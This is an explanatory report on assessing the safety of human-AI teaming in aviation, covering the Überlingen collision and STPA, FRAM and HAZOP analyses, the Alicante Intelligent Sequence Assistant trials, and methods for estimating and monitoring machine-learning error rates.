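In the runway example, if the AI is treated as a component, 10 of the 20 bad clearances began with an AI failure that the controller did not catch, and the other 10 were the controller's alone. But if the designer promised only 99% accuracy in these cases, the AI met its specification and did not fail. If people keep safety agency, all 20 could count as controller errors, because the controller gave every clearance. An airport will probably ask for better software if it counts AI failures, or pay for more training if it counts controller errors.

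The analyst can avoid the problem by recording the AI's wrong advice and the controller's acceptance of it as separate events. When both occur, the result is a joint error. This keeps the calculation the same whether a court or regulator later blames the designer, the controller or both.

Giving someone responsibility does not by itself make that person an effective barrier. A controller needs the time, information and skill to reject bad advice. In the timed example, there were only 5 seconds to spare, and legal responsibility would not have given the controller any more time. One interviewee described the same difficulty in future cockpits, where people who have done very little for a long time would have to identify the root cause of a problem and know what to do.

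### Replacing a second pilot with automation

EASA commissioned research on a harder case, in which automation takes over some of a crew member's work. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, known as extended minimum-crew operations. A later step could be a single pilot for the whole flight. The research covered cockpit automation in general, not AI in particular, but modelling either one requires asking what the second pilot did and whether something else can do it equally well.

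Roelen (2023) set out the method in *Baseline Risk Assessment Framework*. It covers more than two dozen scenarios in cruise flight, such as an engine failure or a medical emergency. Roelen laid out each scenario much like an event tree and listed the tasks of both pilots and the functions of the aircraft at each branching point, first for a normal crew and then with one pilot resting. This approach is close to the crew-member representation. Roelen planned to assign probabilities to the branches later.

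In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared the scenarios in words instead of giving those probabilities. They drew on published research, industry interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments, and concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

One obstacle was cross-checking. An aircraft system might check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no existing solution that covered everything a second pilot checks. A pilot flying alone would have to check their own work and, as Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) point out in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, could then be the common cause of both an error and the failure to catch it.

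Detecting pilot incapacitation was another obstacle. A second pilot can notice illogical inputs, sweating or a change in skin colour, and can ask questions. In a 1971 simulation, colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to notice subtle incapacitation. The final report found that current sensors were not accurate enough to match a human colleague. Simons et al. (2025) warn that a lone pilot's sudden loss of consciousness might be catastrophic because that pilot might be unable to wake the other in time.

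Medical standards for pilots use a much simpler model of the second pilot. According to *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), published by the pilots' union ALPA, the "1 percent rule" assumes that a second pilot reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000. US records from the 1980s show a large benefit: in all 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights cited in the single-pilot report, the other pilot recovered the aircraft. But 51 cases are too few to establish a very low failure rate, because they are statistically compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 17. A single factor also leaves out everything the second pilot does when both pilots are healthy.

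Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. Each crew flew two scenarios, one with a sick passenger and one with a double hydraulic failure. The captain was always the resting pilot. In 8 of the 18 runs, the pilot flying decided to divert without waiting for the captain to return to duty, and in four of those the choice of airport later changed. One pilot had chosen Lisbon without noticing that severe crosswinds had closed it.

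These results do not give an error rate for lone pilots. In every run, one pilot was alone when the trouble began, so there were no two-pilot runs for comparison. The researchers also considered the sample too small to estimate probabilities. A second pilot does not always catch a mistake. In another crew, the captain had already returned to the cockpit and at first chose Lisbon too.

The experiment also revealed behaviour that a list of tasks would leave out. The procedure told captains not to act or take part in decisions for 15 minutes after the call to return, to allow for grogginess after sleep, but in 11 of the 18 runs they did not fully comply. Junior pilots said they might hesitate to wake a captain without a good reason. During the hydraulic failure, pilots flying alone rated their mental workload from close to 0 to the maximum of 10, so a single workload multiplier would describe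 few of them well. An agent-based model could include the junior pilots' hesitation and the captains' early involvement, but only if the analyst already knew about them.

Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the new systems meant to compensate for the missing pilot, so they could not assess how well those systems would work. The study's conclusion about equivalent safety therefore does not show that automation can never replace a second pilot. EASA took the current cockpit as its reference and decided to concentrate first on advanced cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. It would consider new crew arrangements only after that technology had a proven safety benefit. Pilots in the A350 experiment suggested one such aid, a system that recommends alternate airports and gives a lone pilot a second opinion. An assessment of it would have to consider over-reliance as well as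 the errors it might prevent.

### Choosing a representation

A workable rule is to use the simplest representation in which the decision under consideration could change the result. The AI's authority rules out some representations, and the decision usually determines which of the remaining ones to use.

| Representation | Authority it suits | Decision it can support | Runway example |
|---|---|---|---|
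| Component | Any, if the task is narrow and a backup limits the harm | Does the AI meet its reliability target? | Whether to accept a new software version |
| Performance-shaping factor | The AI advises and a person decides (EASA's Level 1) | Do people make fewer errors with the AI? | Whether to introduce the adviser |
| Crew member | The AI takes over part of a person's work (mostly Level 2) | Can the organisation change who does what? | Whether to remove a second controller who checks clearances |
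| Agent | The AI and people keep reacting to each other, or the AI acts by itself (Levels 2 and 3) | How much time or space does the operation need? | Whether to reduce the spacing between arrivals |

The same adviser can appear in all four rows. It never has more authority than a Level 1 system, but it can still need a more detailed model, depending on how the airport plans to use it. Two multipliers and an error rate may be enough if the airport only wants to know whether the adviser reduces bad clearances. If the airport also wants to bring arrivals closer together, the model has to include time, because a few seconds' delay can decide the outcome.

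## Finding how people and AI can fail together

Fault trees, multipliers and simulations depend on somebody having thought of what could go wrong, so before assigning numbers, an analyst needs a systematic way to look for failures that involve both the person and the AI system. Three methods can help. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst traces who instructs whom. In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the analyst looks at how ordinary work varies. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team considers how each step of an operation could deviate from the plan.

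### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, lists 71 deaths. Both aircraft carried the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which uses no AI. When the TCAS units on two aircraft predict a collision, they coordinate opposite manoeuvres, and each gives its crew a "resolution advisory" to climb or descend.

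TCAS told the 757 to descend and the Tu-154 to climb, but the controller told the Tu-154 to descend. According to the accident summary *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, the Tu-154 crew kept descending. When the controller repeated the instruction and told them to hurry, they acknowledged it immediately but did not mention the TCAS advisory. Fourteen seconds after the first advisories, TCAS told the 757 to descend faster. Its crew did so, and then told the controller for the first time that they were in a TCAS descent. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS told the Tu-154 to climb faster.

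The BFU concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. But the guidance for pilots was unclear. The TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which could mean that the controller's instructions took priority. The German broadcaster DW reported that European officials believed pilots had to follow TCAS, while Russian officials expected their pilots to consider the instructions from both TCAS and the controller before deciding. The BFU, quoted by FlightGlobal, argued that pilots should obey TCAS because its design allows only one procedure after an advisory, which is to follow it.

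In November 2003, ICAO changed its rules so that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. The BFU had recommended this. Japan had also recommended it in a report on a 2001 near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft, but that report came out eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

### Tracing instructions with STPA

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed STPA for accidents like this one. As *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains, many accidents come from unsafe interactions between parts that are all working correctly. The standard tutorial is Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018). The method has four steps, shown here for Überlingen:

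1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is a mid-air collision, and the hazard is two aircraft flying too close together.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The controller and TCAS both instruct the crew. The crew can report to the controller by radio, but TCAS has no link to the controller.
3. **List the unsafe control actions.** For each instruction, the analyst considers whether it could be dangerous if it were missing, if someone gave it at all, if it came too early or too late, or if it stopped too soon or went on too long. "Descend" is a normal instruction, but it is unsafe while TCAS is telling the same crew to climb.
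4. **Write loss scenarios.** These explain why someone might take the unsafe action. For people, the analyst looks for missing or delayed feedback, a wrong understanding of how the system behaves, and faulty procedures or documents. When the controller repeated the instruction to descend, neither crew had reported an advisory, and the pilots' guide was ambiguous.

An analyst could have found this conflict without an accident or a failure rate. The diagram shows two sources of instructions for one crew, which should lead the analyst to ask what the crew does when the instructions conflict. It also shows that the controller may not know when TCAS has issued an instruction. The 2003 rule lets the crew know which instruction to follow, but it does not solve this second problem by itself.

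Basic STPA gives limited guidance on analysing how several decision-makers coordinate. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017), added steps for this in an extension called STPA-Coordination. The analyst checks four ways coordination can be flawed and nine elements it depends on, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) applied the extension to teams of people and autonomous systems.

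For an AI system that advises a tower controller on the runway sequence, these elements lead to questions such as:

- **Authority:** does the controller know whether a new sequence is a suggestion or already in force?
- **Communication:** if the controller changes the plan by radio, does the AI system receive that information?
- **Predictability:** can the controller tell when the sequence is likely to change again?
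- **Common understanding:** are the controller and the AI system using the same speed for the arriving aircraft?

*Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, an earlier presentation (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), includes the line "Coordination ≠ communication". At Überlingen, for example, communication between the controller and the Tu-154 crew worked, since the crew heard the controller and answered promptly, but the controller and TCAS were giving the crew opposite instructions.

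*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA-Coordination to a five-day Norwegian military course where trainees controlled up to three drones. Trainees alternated between two roles, and sometimes could not tell whether a message from the other operator was an order or a suggestion. Automatic alerts sometimes overwhelmed them. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a radio link failed or a battery ran low, so an analyst who looked only for drone failures would have missed that trainees were still unsure whether the drones would continue their tasks and which sensors they would prioritise.

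Stensrud and colleagues say their analysis with STPA-Coordination was more complete than an ad hoc analysis could be, but they did not compare it with another method. Observers on the course had already recorded coordination problems, which prompted the analysis. The study therefore shows that STPA-Coordination can organise known problems and turn them into design requirements, but it is weaker evidence that the method predicts new ones.

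Johnson compared STPA-Coordination with the official hazard analysis for integrating uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations. STPA-Coordination produced hazardous scenarios and recommendations that the official analysis did not include. This is encouraging, although Johnson had also invented the method.

A related extension, STPA-Teaming, focuses on combinations of actions. In the NASA paper *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (2025), Neogi, Graydon and colleagues describe how MIT researchers look for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. For example, two controllers might each assume the other is watching an aircraft, or both might give it instructions. The MIT team reviewed 101 interactions in aerospace systems and found that systems not yet in service tended to have more complex forms of shared control. The sample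 was not representative because most of the systems came from papers about teaming.

These analyses take time and can produce a lot of output. Pennington and colleagues needed 54 hours to model a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed one. *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination* (Matarazzo, 2025) derived 139 design constraints from a single coordination relationship in an autonomous space system. STPA does not assign probabilities, so a team with 139 constraints needs another way to prioritize them.

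### Following ordinary variation with FRAM

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) on the idea that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments. The analyst first lists the functions an operation needs, such as estimating an arrival time, choosing a sequence and giving a clearance. Each function has up to six aspects: the input that starts it, its output, its preconditions, the resources it uses, its time limits, and the rules or plans that control it. The analyst then links functions wherever one's output affects an aspect of another.

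The analyst next describes how each output normally varies. A clearance may come a little late, or an estimate may be slightly wrong. The analyst then looks for variations that could reinforce each other, which Hollnagel calls resonance, and considers how to reduce or monitor them.

Controllers usually separate aircraft early enough that TCAS doesn't have to issue an advisory. If a controller acts late, the controller and TCAS may both send instructions to the same crew. An STPA diagram shows that these instructions can conflict, while a FRAM analysis helps to explain why they rarely do and what could make conflicts more common.

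FRAM is also useful when nobody has made an obvious error. The runway adviser, for example, predicted 18 seconds to spare. That margin would disappear if the arrival came 8 seconds earlier than predicted, the controller gave the clearance 6 seconds later than usual, and the departing crew took 5 seconds longer than usual to line up. Nobody would report any of these differences as an incident, but they add up to 19 seconds.

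Most FRAM analyses are qualitative, so an analyst is more likely to write "late" than "6 seconds". The method also depends on knowing how people really do the work, and the diagram can become hard to read as links are added. For a new AI system, the analyst may not yet know how much its output varies. FRAM also does not require analysts to ask who has the final say, so they can miss unclear authority.

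### Going step by step with HAZOP

Chemical engineers originally developed HAZOP for process plants. A team that includes designers, operators and human-factors specialists works through a description of the operation and checks each step against guidewords such as "not done", "reverse", "more", "less", "as well as", "other than", "sooner" and "later". For each deviation that could happen, the team records the causes, consequences, existing safeguards and recommendations.

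At Überlingen, one step would be "the crew follows the advisory". Applying "reverse" to this step gives a crew that descends when TCAS advises a climb. "As well as" might lead the team to consider a controller's instruction that arrives at the same time, but only if someone in the room makes the connection, whereas in STPA the instruction would already be on the diagram.

HAZOP describes failures more specifically than FRAM, and the people who do the job can say immediately whether a safeguard would work. But the team usually considers one deviation at a time. In the 18-second example, it might correctly judge that an 8-second error, a 6-second delay and a slow line-up are each harmless on their own, but never add them together.

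| Method | Most likely to find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| STPA with the coordination extension | Conflicting instructions, missing feedback and unclear authority | Small, normal variations that add up |
| FRAM | Combinations of variations that are harmless individually | Unclear authority and specific kinds of wrong advice |
| HAZOP | Specific deviations, and whether operators have a safeguard against them | Combinations across several steps, and failures unknown to the team |

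These differences are inferred mainly from how the methods work, because there is little direct evidence on how many hazards each one finds. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) compares them on automatic emergency braking in cars, but it uses a model of technology acceptance to judge how applicable they are rather than counting the hazards they missed. The paper also discusses combining the methods, which seems sensible for human-AI teams if there is enough time.

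### The Intelligent Sequence Assistant at Alicante

Stroeve and colleagues give the most detailed aviation example of this kind of work. Their subject, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), is a prototype for the control tower at Alicante, Spain's busiest single-runway airport. ISA recommends the order in which arriving and departing aircraft should use the runway, and has three main parts:

- **Arrival-time estimate.** A machine learning model uses an aircraft's type, position and speed to predict how many seconds remain until it lands. There is one model for each runway direction. The developers trained them on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic, with roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures.
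- **Sequence optimiser.** Conventional mathematical optimisation, with no machine learning, turns the estimates into a sequence. It also takes into account taxi times, assigned take-off times and the wake each aircraft leaves behind.
- **Explanations.** ISA gives a short reason for each change, such as "BAW412 approaching too fast". The design allows for six levels of detail, although the developers did not pursue the two deepest.

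An error in the arrival-time estimate can therefore cause a bad sequence even if the optimiser makes no mistake, and the explanation may then give a clear but wrong reason for that sequence.

In one example, a Ryanair flight is due to land first, a KLM flight to take off second, and a British Airways flight to land third. The British Airways flight is approaching too fast, so ISA moves it ahead of the KLM departure. The affected strips on the controller's display blink, and a magenta box marks the change. The controller can accept the new sequence by letting the British Airways flight land before the KLM flight takes off. To reject it, the controller selects the KLM flight and clears it for take-off by radio, and ISA restores the original order.

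Stroeve and colleagues call this tacit interaction. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new sequence stays on the display. This saves a busy controller from pressing an "accept" button, but it makes joint errors harder to analyse because the display can look the same whether the controller has checked the new sequence or never seen it.

ISA is at EASA's level 2A, so the controller's decision overrides ISA's, whereas TCAS overrides the controller. But ISA can change the displayed plan without the controller's explicit approval, and the controller remains responsible for the result. Neogi and colleagues point out that when one agent has the authority to do something and another is responsible for the outcome, the responsible one has the extra task of monitoring. They also note that when everything is going well, missed monitoring usually goes unnoticed.

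### A distracted controller and one who disagrees

Stroeve and colleagues constructed two critical scenarios, each with one arrival and one departure. For each scenario, they considered what would happen if ISA's arrival-time estimate were right and if it were wrong.

In the scenario with a distracted controller, the arrival is first in the sequence and the departure is waiting beside the runway. ISA calculates that the departure has time to go first and changes the sequence. Something near the runway distracts the controller, who misses the change. After some confusion and delay, the controller looks at the display and clears the departure for take-off. By then the arrival is too close, and its crew go around.

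The other scenario starts with the departure first. ISA calculates that there is no longer enough time and moves the arrival ahead of it. The controller disagrees and clears the departure anyway.

| Scenario | ISA's estimate is right | ISA's estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The controller is distracted | The advice was good at first, but the clearance comes too late and the arrival goes around | The estimate error and the delay both reduce the gap, and the arrival goes around |
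| The controller disagrees | The controller was too optimistic, and the arrival may have to go around | The controller was right, and the departure leaves on time |

Counting how often controllers reject ISA's advice is a poor measure of safety, because rejecting it can be either a wrongful override or a successful correction, depending on whether ISA is right.

The distracted controller's case is harder to classify. If the estimate was wrong, this is a joint error. If it was right, ISA's advice was good and the controller followed it, but the outcome was bad because the advice had gone out of date. ISA constantly recalculates the sequence, so an analyst would also need to know whether it would reverse the change in time and whether the controller would notice. In either scenario, the aircraft could collide if nobody recognised the danger soon enough.

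### What the ISA assessments found and changed

The ISA team used several methods as the design developed. Focus groups with controllers and supervisors helped the team decide what ISA should do and what should remain with the controller. One expert and a moderator completed a 108-question safety questionnaire in less than two hours. It showed that the team had not yet analysed conditions such as fuel emergencies, hijackings and possibly military activity, and that it needed to know more about how ISA could fail and whether controllers would notice.

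To prepare for the HAZOP, analysts drew up a timeline of the interaction. For each moment, they recorded the actual situation, what the controller probably believed and what ISA had calculated. This made it easier to see where the controller's beliefs and ISA's calculations might differ.

The HAZOP took place over one day in Madrid, between two rounds of simulator tests. Six people took part: a chair, a secretary, ISA's product owner (who was also a tower supervisor) and three controllers who had already used ISA in a simulator. They considered normal use, a handover between controllers and a go-around. No data scientists attended, so the group did not examine the causes of errors inside ISA.

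Two guidewords gave quite different results for the fast-approaching aircraft:

- **"Not done":** ISA fails to notice that the aircraft is too fast. The group thought the controller would change the sequence without ISA, perhaps a little late, and did not consider this a safety problem.
- **"Other than":** ISA gives a false alarm and changes a sequence that was fine. The group considered this more serious, because it could create a dangerous sequence and reduce trust in ISA.

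The judgement on "not done" seems optimistic. The group's worksheet lists an unsafe landing sequence among the possible consequences, and the safeguards depend on a controller or flight crew noticing the speed. A controller who has come to rely on ISA may be slower to notice it.

The HAZOP group recommended considering a short delay before ISA changes the sequence and a function to accept or reject the change. Both would address the weakness of tacit acceptance. The group also suggested limiting changes to three flight strips, to prevent a cascade of new sequences, and training controllers to spot false alarms. The controllers proposed using ISA only some of the time so they would keep their skills. By the end they were confident that they could compensate for ISA's failures, but nobody had tested this.

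As another check, the design team spent a day with human-factors specialists comparing ISA with 95 requirements from a larger set by Barry Kirwan, who also co-wrote the ISA assessment. Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) contains 165 requirements in eight areas, drawn from existing human-factors knowledge and the gaps that AI creates. The set is broader than a regulator's because it includes subjects such as staff well-being and organisational readiness. A later web version has 180, and the team selected the 95 that suited ISA's level of authority and stage of development.

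ISA met most of these requirements. Those it did not meet included estimating its own uncertainty and showing which data it had ignored. The design team answered the questions itself, so the result is less independent. For example, the team counted the requirement to detect human errors as met because ISA blinks when a controller does something that appears unsafe. But if the arrival-time estimate is wrong, ISA could blink when the controller is right.

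In spring 2025, eight tower controllers with 3 to 17 years of experience each took part in a session in a full training simulator of the Alicante tower. The traffic included a busy period with 40 arrivals and departures an hour, and the controllers could choose whether to use ISA. In interviews afterwards, they said ISA was useful as an additional safety net and explained itself clearly, but was somewhat too cautious. They asked for more visible sequence changes, faster updates, earlier explanations and a clearer meaning for the blinking alerts. The last request suggests that the alerts could formally meet a requirement without being clear to controllers.

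Early feedback led to a real-time version of ISA with a better display. After the simulator sessions, the development and management teams also accepted recommendations to:

- show how certain ISA is about its advice
- develop the arrival-time model with data from real operations
- make sequence changes easier to see and reduce delays in updating them
- train controllers to recognise conditions in which ISA is less reliable
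- have controllers regularly work without ISA.

These were plans for further development, and Stroeve and colleagues do not report testing a version that included them. They concluded that ISA was not ready for the next stage, testing in an operational environment.

Some improvements could also create new hazards. For example, ISA might be more efficient if it adapted to each controller's working style. Stroeve and colleagues warn that controllers would then be working with different safety margins, which could reduce ISA's value for safety and complicate teamwork.

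### What remained uncertain about ISA

Stroeve and colleagues rated safety as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable compared with current operations. They could not rule out any of the three ratings for the early design. For the final prototype, they ruled out "unacceptable" but could not choose between the other two. They describe these results as illustrative. They did not calculate the probability of a runway incursion or a collision, so the assessment does not show whether ISA would make either less likely.

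The biggest gap was that the simulator sessions did not test whether controllers would detect wrong advice, although the HAZOP had recommended it. Even if eight controllers find ISA helpful, that does not show what they would do when it is wrong. Stroeve and colleagues recommend new simulator sessions with wrong advice inserted on purpose. They also propose running an agent-based model many times with random variations (Monte Carlo simulation) to estimate the probability of a runway incursion.

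Stroeve and colleagues did not use FRAM, and they list STPA only as a possible addition to their framework, so the ISA case cannot show whether either method would have found hazards that the HAZOP missed. The case also gives no error rate for ISA in real traffic. They recommend testing the arrival-time model on data from real operations, including abnormal winds and military aircraft.

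## Estimating how often the AI is wrong

The runway adviser in the earlier calculations was wrong 1 time in 100. For a real system, an analyst would probably start from the developer's accuracy figure and might read "99% accurate" as a 1% failure probability. That is valid only if the test cases resemble the situations that could lead to the accident in the model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI makes 100,000 recommendations a year, and that in 10,000 of these cases the gap is too short for a departure. A program that always recommended clearing the departure would be 90% accurate, yet wrong in every dangerous case. Wrongly advising the controller to hold a departure loses the airport a minute or two, while wrongly advising clearance may force an arrival to go around. The fault tree needs the rate of wrong advice to clear, as a share of the 10,000 short gaps only.

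*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that, for advanced AI in general, a capability score is an input to a risk model and is by itself little indication of how likely harm is.

### Errors with and without a warning

Some errors come with a warning. For example, the adviser might show low confidence, or withdraw its recommendation when two radar sources disagree. The controller then has to work without advice for a while, much as after an ordinary equipment failure. An error without a warning needs its own branch in the model because it looks the same on the display as good advice.

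Developers can turn some unsignalled errors into signalled ones by adding a monitor that rejects suspicious outputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures to evaluate monitors. Safety gain is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor rejects, residual hazard is the share it lets through, and availability cost is the share of good outputs it rejects. Suppose the adviser is wrong in 100 of the 10,000 short gaps, and a monitor withholds 70 of the wrong recommendations and 495 of the right ones. The safety gain is 70%, the residual hazard 30% and the availability cost 5%. The controller now sees 30 wrong recommendations instead of 100, but about seven in eight of the monitor's rejections are false alarms.

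Dario and colleagues also sort errors by the input that led to them. Their example is a camera system that finds the runway during landing. The input may lie outside the operating domain, for example because the aircraft is approaching from too far to one side. It may lie inside the domain but look unlike the training images. Or it may be an ordinary image that the system gets wrong, often for no identifiable reason.

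These distinctions are hard to apply in practice. The operating domain in this study excluded fog, but the image data included no weather records, so the domain monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angles. A foggy image taken from the right position would pass the check. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the original training set, about 64%, were within the permitted range of positions and angles, and they removed the rest before training. Accuracy measured on a test set with the same mixture would not describe either normal use or use outside the domain.

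### Weighting errors by operating condition

To estimate the average error rate in service, the analyst multiplies the error rate under each condition by the share of advice that the AI gives under that condition, and adds up the results:

average error rate = Σ (share of advice under the condition × error rate under the condition)

For the runway adviser, again with invented numbers:

| Condition | Share of advice | Error rate | Contribution |
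|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, light wind | 90% | 0.4% | 0.36% |
| Strong or changing wind | 8% | 3% | 0.24% |
| Outside the operating domain | 2% | 20% | 0.40% |
| All advice | 100% | | 1.00% |

Advice outside the operating domain makes up 2% of the total but accounts for 40% of the errors. If the developer's test set contained 97% ordinary traffic, 3% strong wind and nothing from outside the domain, the software's error rate would be about 0.5% in the test and about 1% in service. At an airport where 30% of the advice came in strong wind and 68% in ordinary traffic, the rate would be about 1.6%.

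*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies the same sum to individual inputs. A model that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same input, so its answer to each possible input is either always right or always wrong. The failure probability is the total probability of meeting an input that the model gets wrong. The randomness comes from the traffic and weather, not from the software. Analysts cannot list every possible input, so they have to group inputs into conditions.

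Rare conditions need extra testing. If 2% of cases fall outside the domain, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 of them. If the AI got 4 of those wrong, its true error rate outside the domain could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. It is better to test several hundred such cases deliberately and then weight their error rate by 2% in the sum.

Deliberate testing can mislead if the results aren't weighted by how often each condition occurs in operation. Dario and colleagues took 2,212 test images of 79 runways and added five kinds of degradation, including fog, blur and sensor noise, at three levels of severity. That suits a comparison of monitors, but a plain average over all the images would give severe fog as much weight as slight noise. Simulated traffic, like that used to train ISA's arrival-time model, has a similar limitation, because someone has to find out how often each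 simulated condition occurs at the real airport.

### From wrong advice to episodes per hour

Risk models often work in events per hour, so the analyst also has to convert errors per recommendation. Suppose the adviser gives 30 pieces of advice an hour and 1% are wrong (both figures are invented). Then

30 × 0.01 = 0.3 wrong pieces of advice an hour,

or one every 3 hours and 20 minutes. But errors often have a persistent cause, such as a stuck wind sensor. If they come in runs of ten, there are

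0.3 / 10 = 0.03 episodes an hour,

or one every 33 hours.

An event tree needs the second figure because its starting event is the onset of the faulty condition. If one stuck sensor causes ten errors, a controller who notices the problem may disregard the rest of the run, while one who trusts the first piece of bad advice may accept all ten. Using 0.3 would model these errors as ten unrelated events, with a fresh chance for the controller to catch each one.

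The analyst also has to know what happens during an episode. If the ten wrong pieces of advice concern ten different pairs of aircraft, the episode creates up to ten opportunities for an accident, but if the AI recalculates the same bad advice ten times for one pair, it creates only one. If controllers usually recognise the problem after three pieces, they receive 0.03 × 3 = 0.09 wrong pieces an hour before they notice, instead of 0.3.

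An average run length can hide a very long run of errors. Nine isolated errors and one run of 91 have an average run length of ten, but the long run could last three hours and affect a whole shift. For a system that recalculates constantly, as ISA does, the analyst first has to decide what counts as one piece of advice. Changes that the controller can see are a more useful unit than internal calculations.

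### One missed image in ten

Pai shows how much runs of errors can matter, using the example of a system that warns taxiing crews about "No Entry" signs. A camera on the aircraft films the view ahead, and a neural network looks for the sign. The system backs up the pilots, who are still expected to see the sign themselves. Pai uses the target from the system's safety assessment, which is at most 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

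The system examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If each image has the same, independent chance *p* of a miss, the chance of missing the sign is

P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images the network misses. The result meets the target exactly when *p* is about 0.124. Pai rounds this down and requires the network to miss no more than 1 image in 10, for which the formula gives about 1 missed sign in 20,000. A network with a seemingly poor error rate can therefore be part of a system that meets its target.

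But misses in successive images are not independent, because glare that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case where the network misses the sign in either all 12 images or none, a miss rate of 1 in 10 per image means missing 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the target.

Pai acknowledges the correlation and argues that the formula is still valid for setting requirements, but not for verifying them. To verify them, testers would have to use realistic sequences of images and check the rate of missed signs as well as missed images. This defence is reasonable, but the sign test is demanding. Testers would need about 15,000 taxi operations past a sign without a single miss to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the target.

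Estimating even the per-image rate takes a lot of data. Pai calculates that testers need 26,393 independent images for a 99.9% chance that the measured rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the true one. Twelve images of the same sign from the same taxiing aircraft provide much less information than twelve independent images. Pai describes the sample size as a pessimistic bound, but also says that the requirements are too optimistic because they leave out false alarms.

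### Measured errors in camera-based landing

Pai derives an acceptable error rate. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) measured the actual error of networks that locate the four corners of a runway in a camera image, so that a computer can work out the aircraft's position. They trained several networks on 10,093 images and validated them on another 1,261. The most accurate had a mean error of 0.5 pixels, and the one they chose for their other tests had a mean error of 0.8.

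The network also estimates its uncertainty as a standard deviation for each corner, typically about 1 pixel. These estimates were slightly too low, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20%. The increase matters for large errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an error above 3 pixels occurs in 0.27% of cases with a standard deviation of 1 pixel and in 1.2% of cases with a standard deviation of 1.2 pixels, more than four times as often.

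Overconfidence can also affect other aircraft systems that use the AI's output. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes a landing system that combines the camera's position estimate with other measurements. Such a system gives more weight to camera readings that appear more certain, so it needs a reliable uncertainty estimate for each one.

Valentin and colleagues added a check, adapted from satellite navigation, that compares the four predicted corners with the known shape of the runway. To test it, they simulated a fault in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The check clearly separated these cases from normal ones. But if all four corners are wrong in a consistent way, they can still fit the runway as seen from a different position, and the check cannot detect the error. Valentin and colleagues do not estimate how often such undetected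 errors occur.

Valentin and colleagues' results are probably better than a pilot would get in service. They cropped each image around the runway beforehand, so the results do not count failures to find the runway. They also split the images at random, so the same runway could appear in both training and validation. Dario and colleagues, who used the same image collection, kept all images of a runway together because they considered them too similar to separate. Their 7,868 usable images showed only 27 runways. Valentin and colleagues call for further tests on real-world images.

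None of this yet gives a probability of wrong advice. To estimate one, an analyst would have to decide what size of position error is dangerous at each distance from the runway, then count how often the system's error exceeds that size without a warning.

### Assurance levels and unfinished standards

The system's certification may not give an analyst an error rate, because regulators and standards bodies mostly plan to rely on development assurance, as they do for other aviation software. This means checking how carefully developers set requirements, choose data, train the model and test it. The required level of care depends on how severe the effects of a failure would be.

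An assurance level does not measure how often an AI system is wrong. Two systems built to the same level can have different error rates, and so can one system used at two airports. According to Pai, failure probabilities were deliberately left out of the established software guidelines. Pai expects regulators to require a numerical target for machine learning components as well as an assurance level, but says current guidance does not explain how to turn such a target into a requirement for the model.

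EASA uses the term "AI assurance" for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operating domain. Such evidence includes robustness tests, representative data and a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. But as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out, no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

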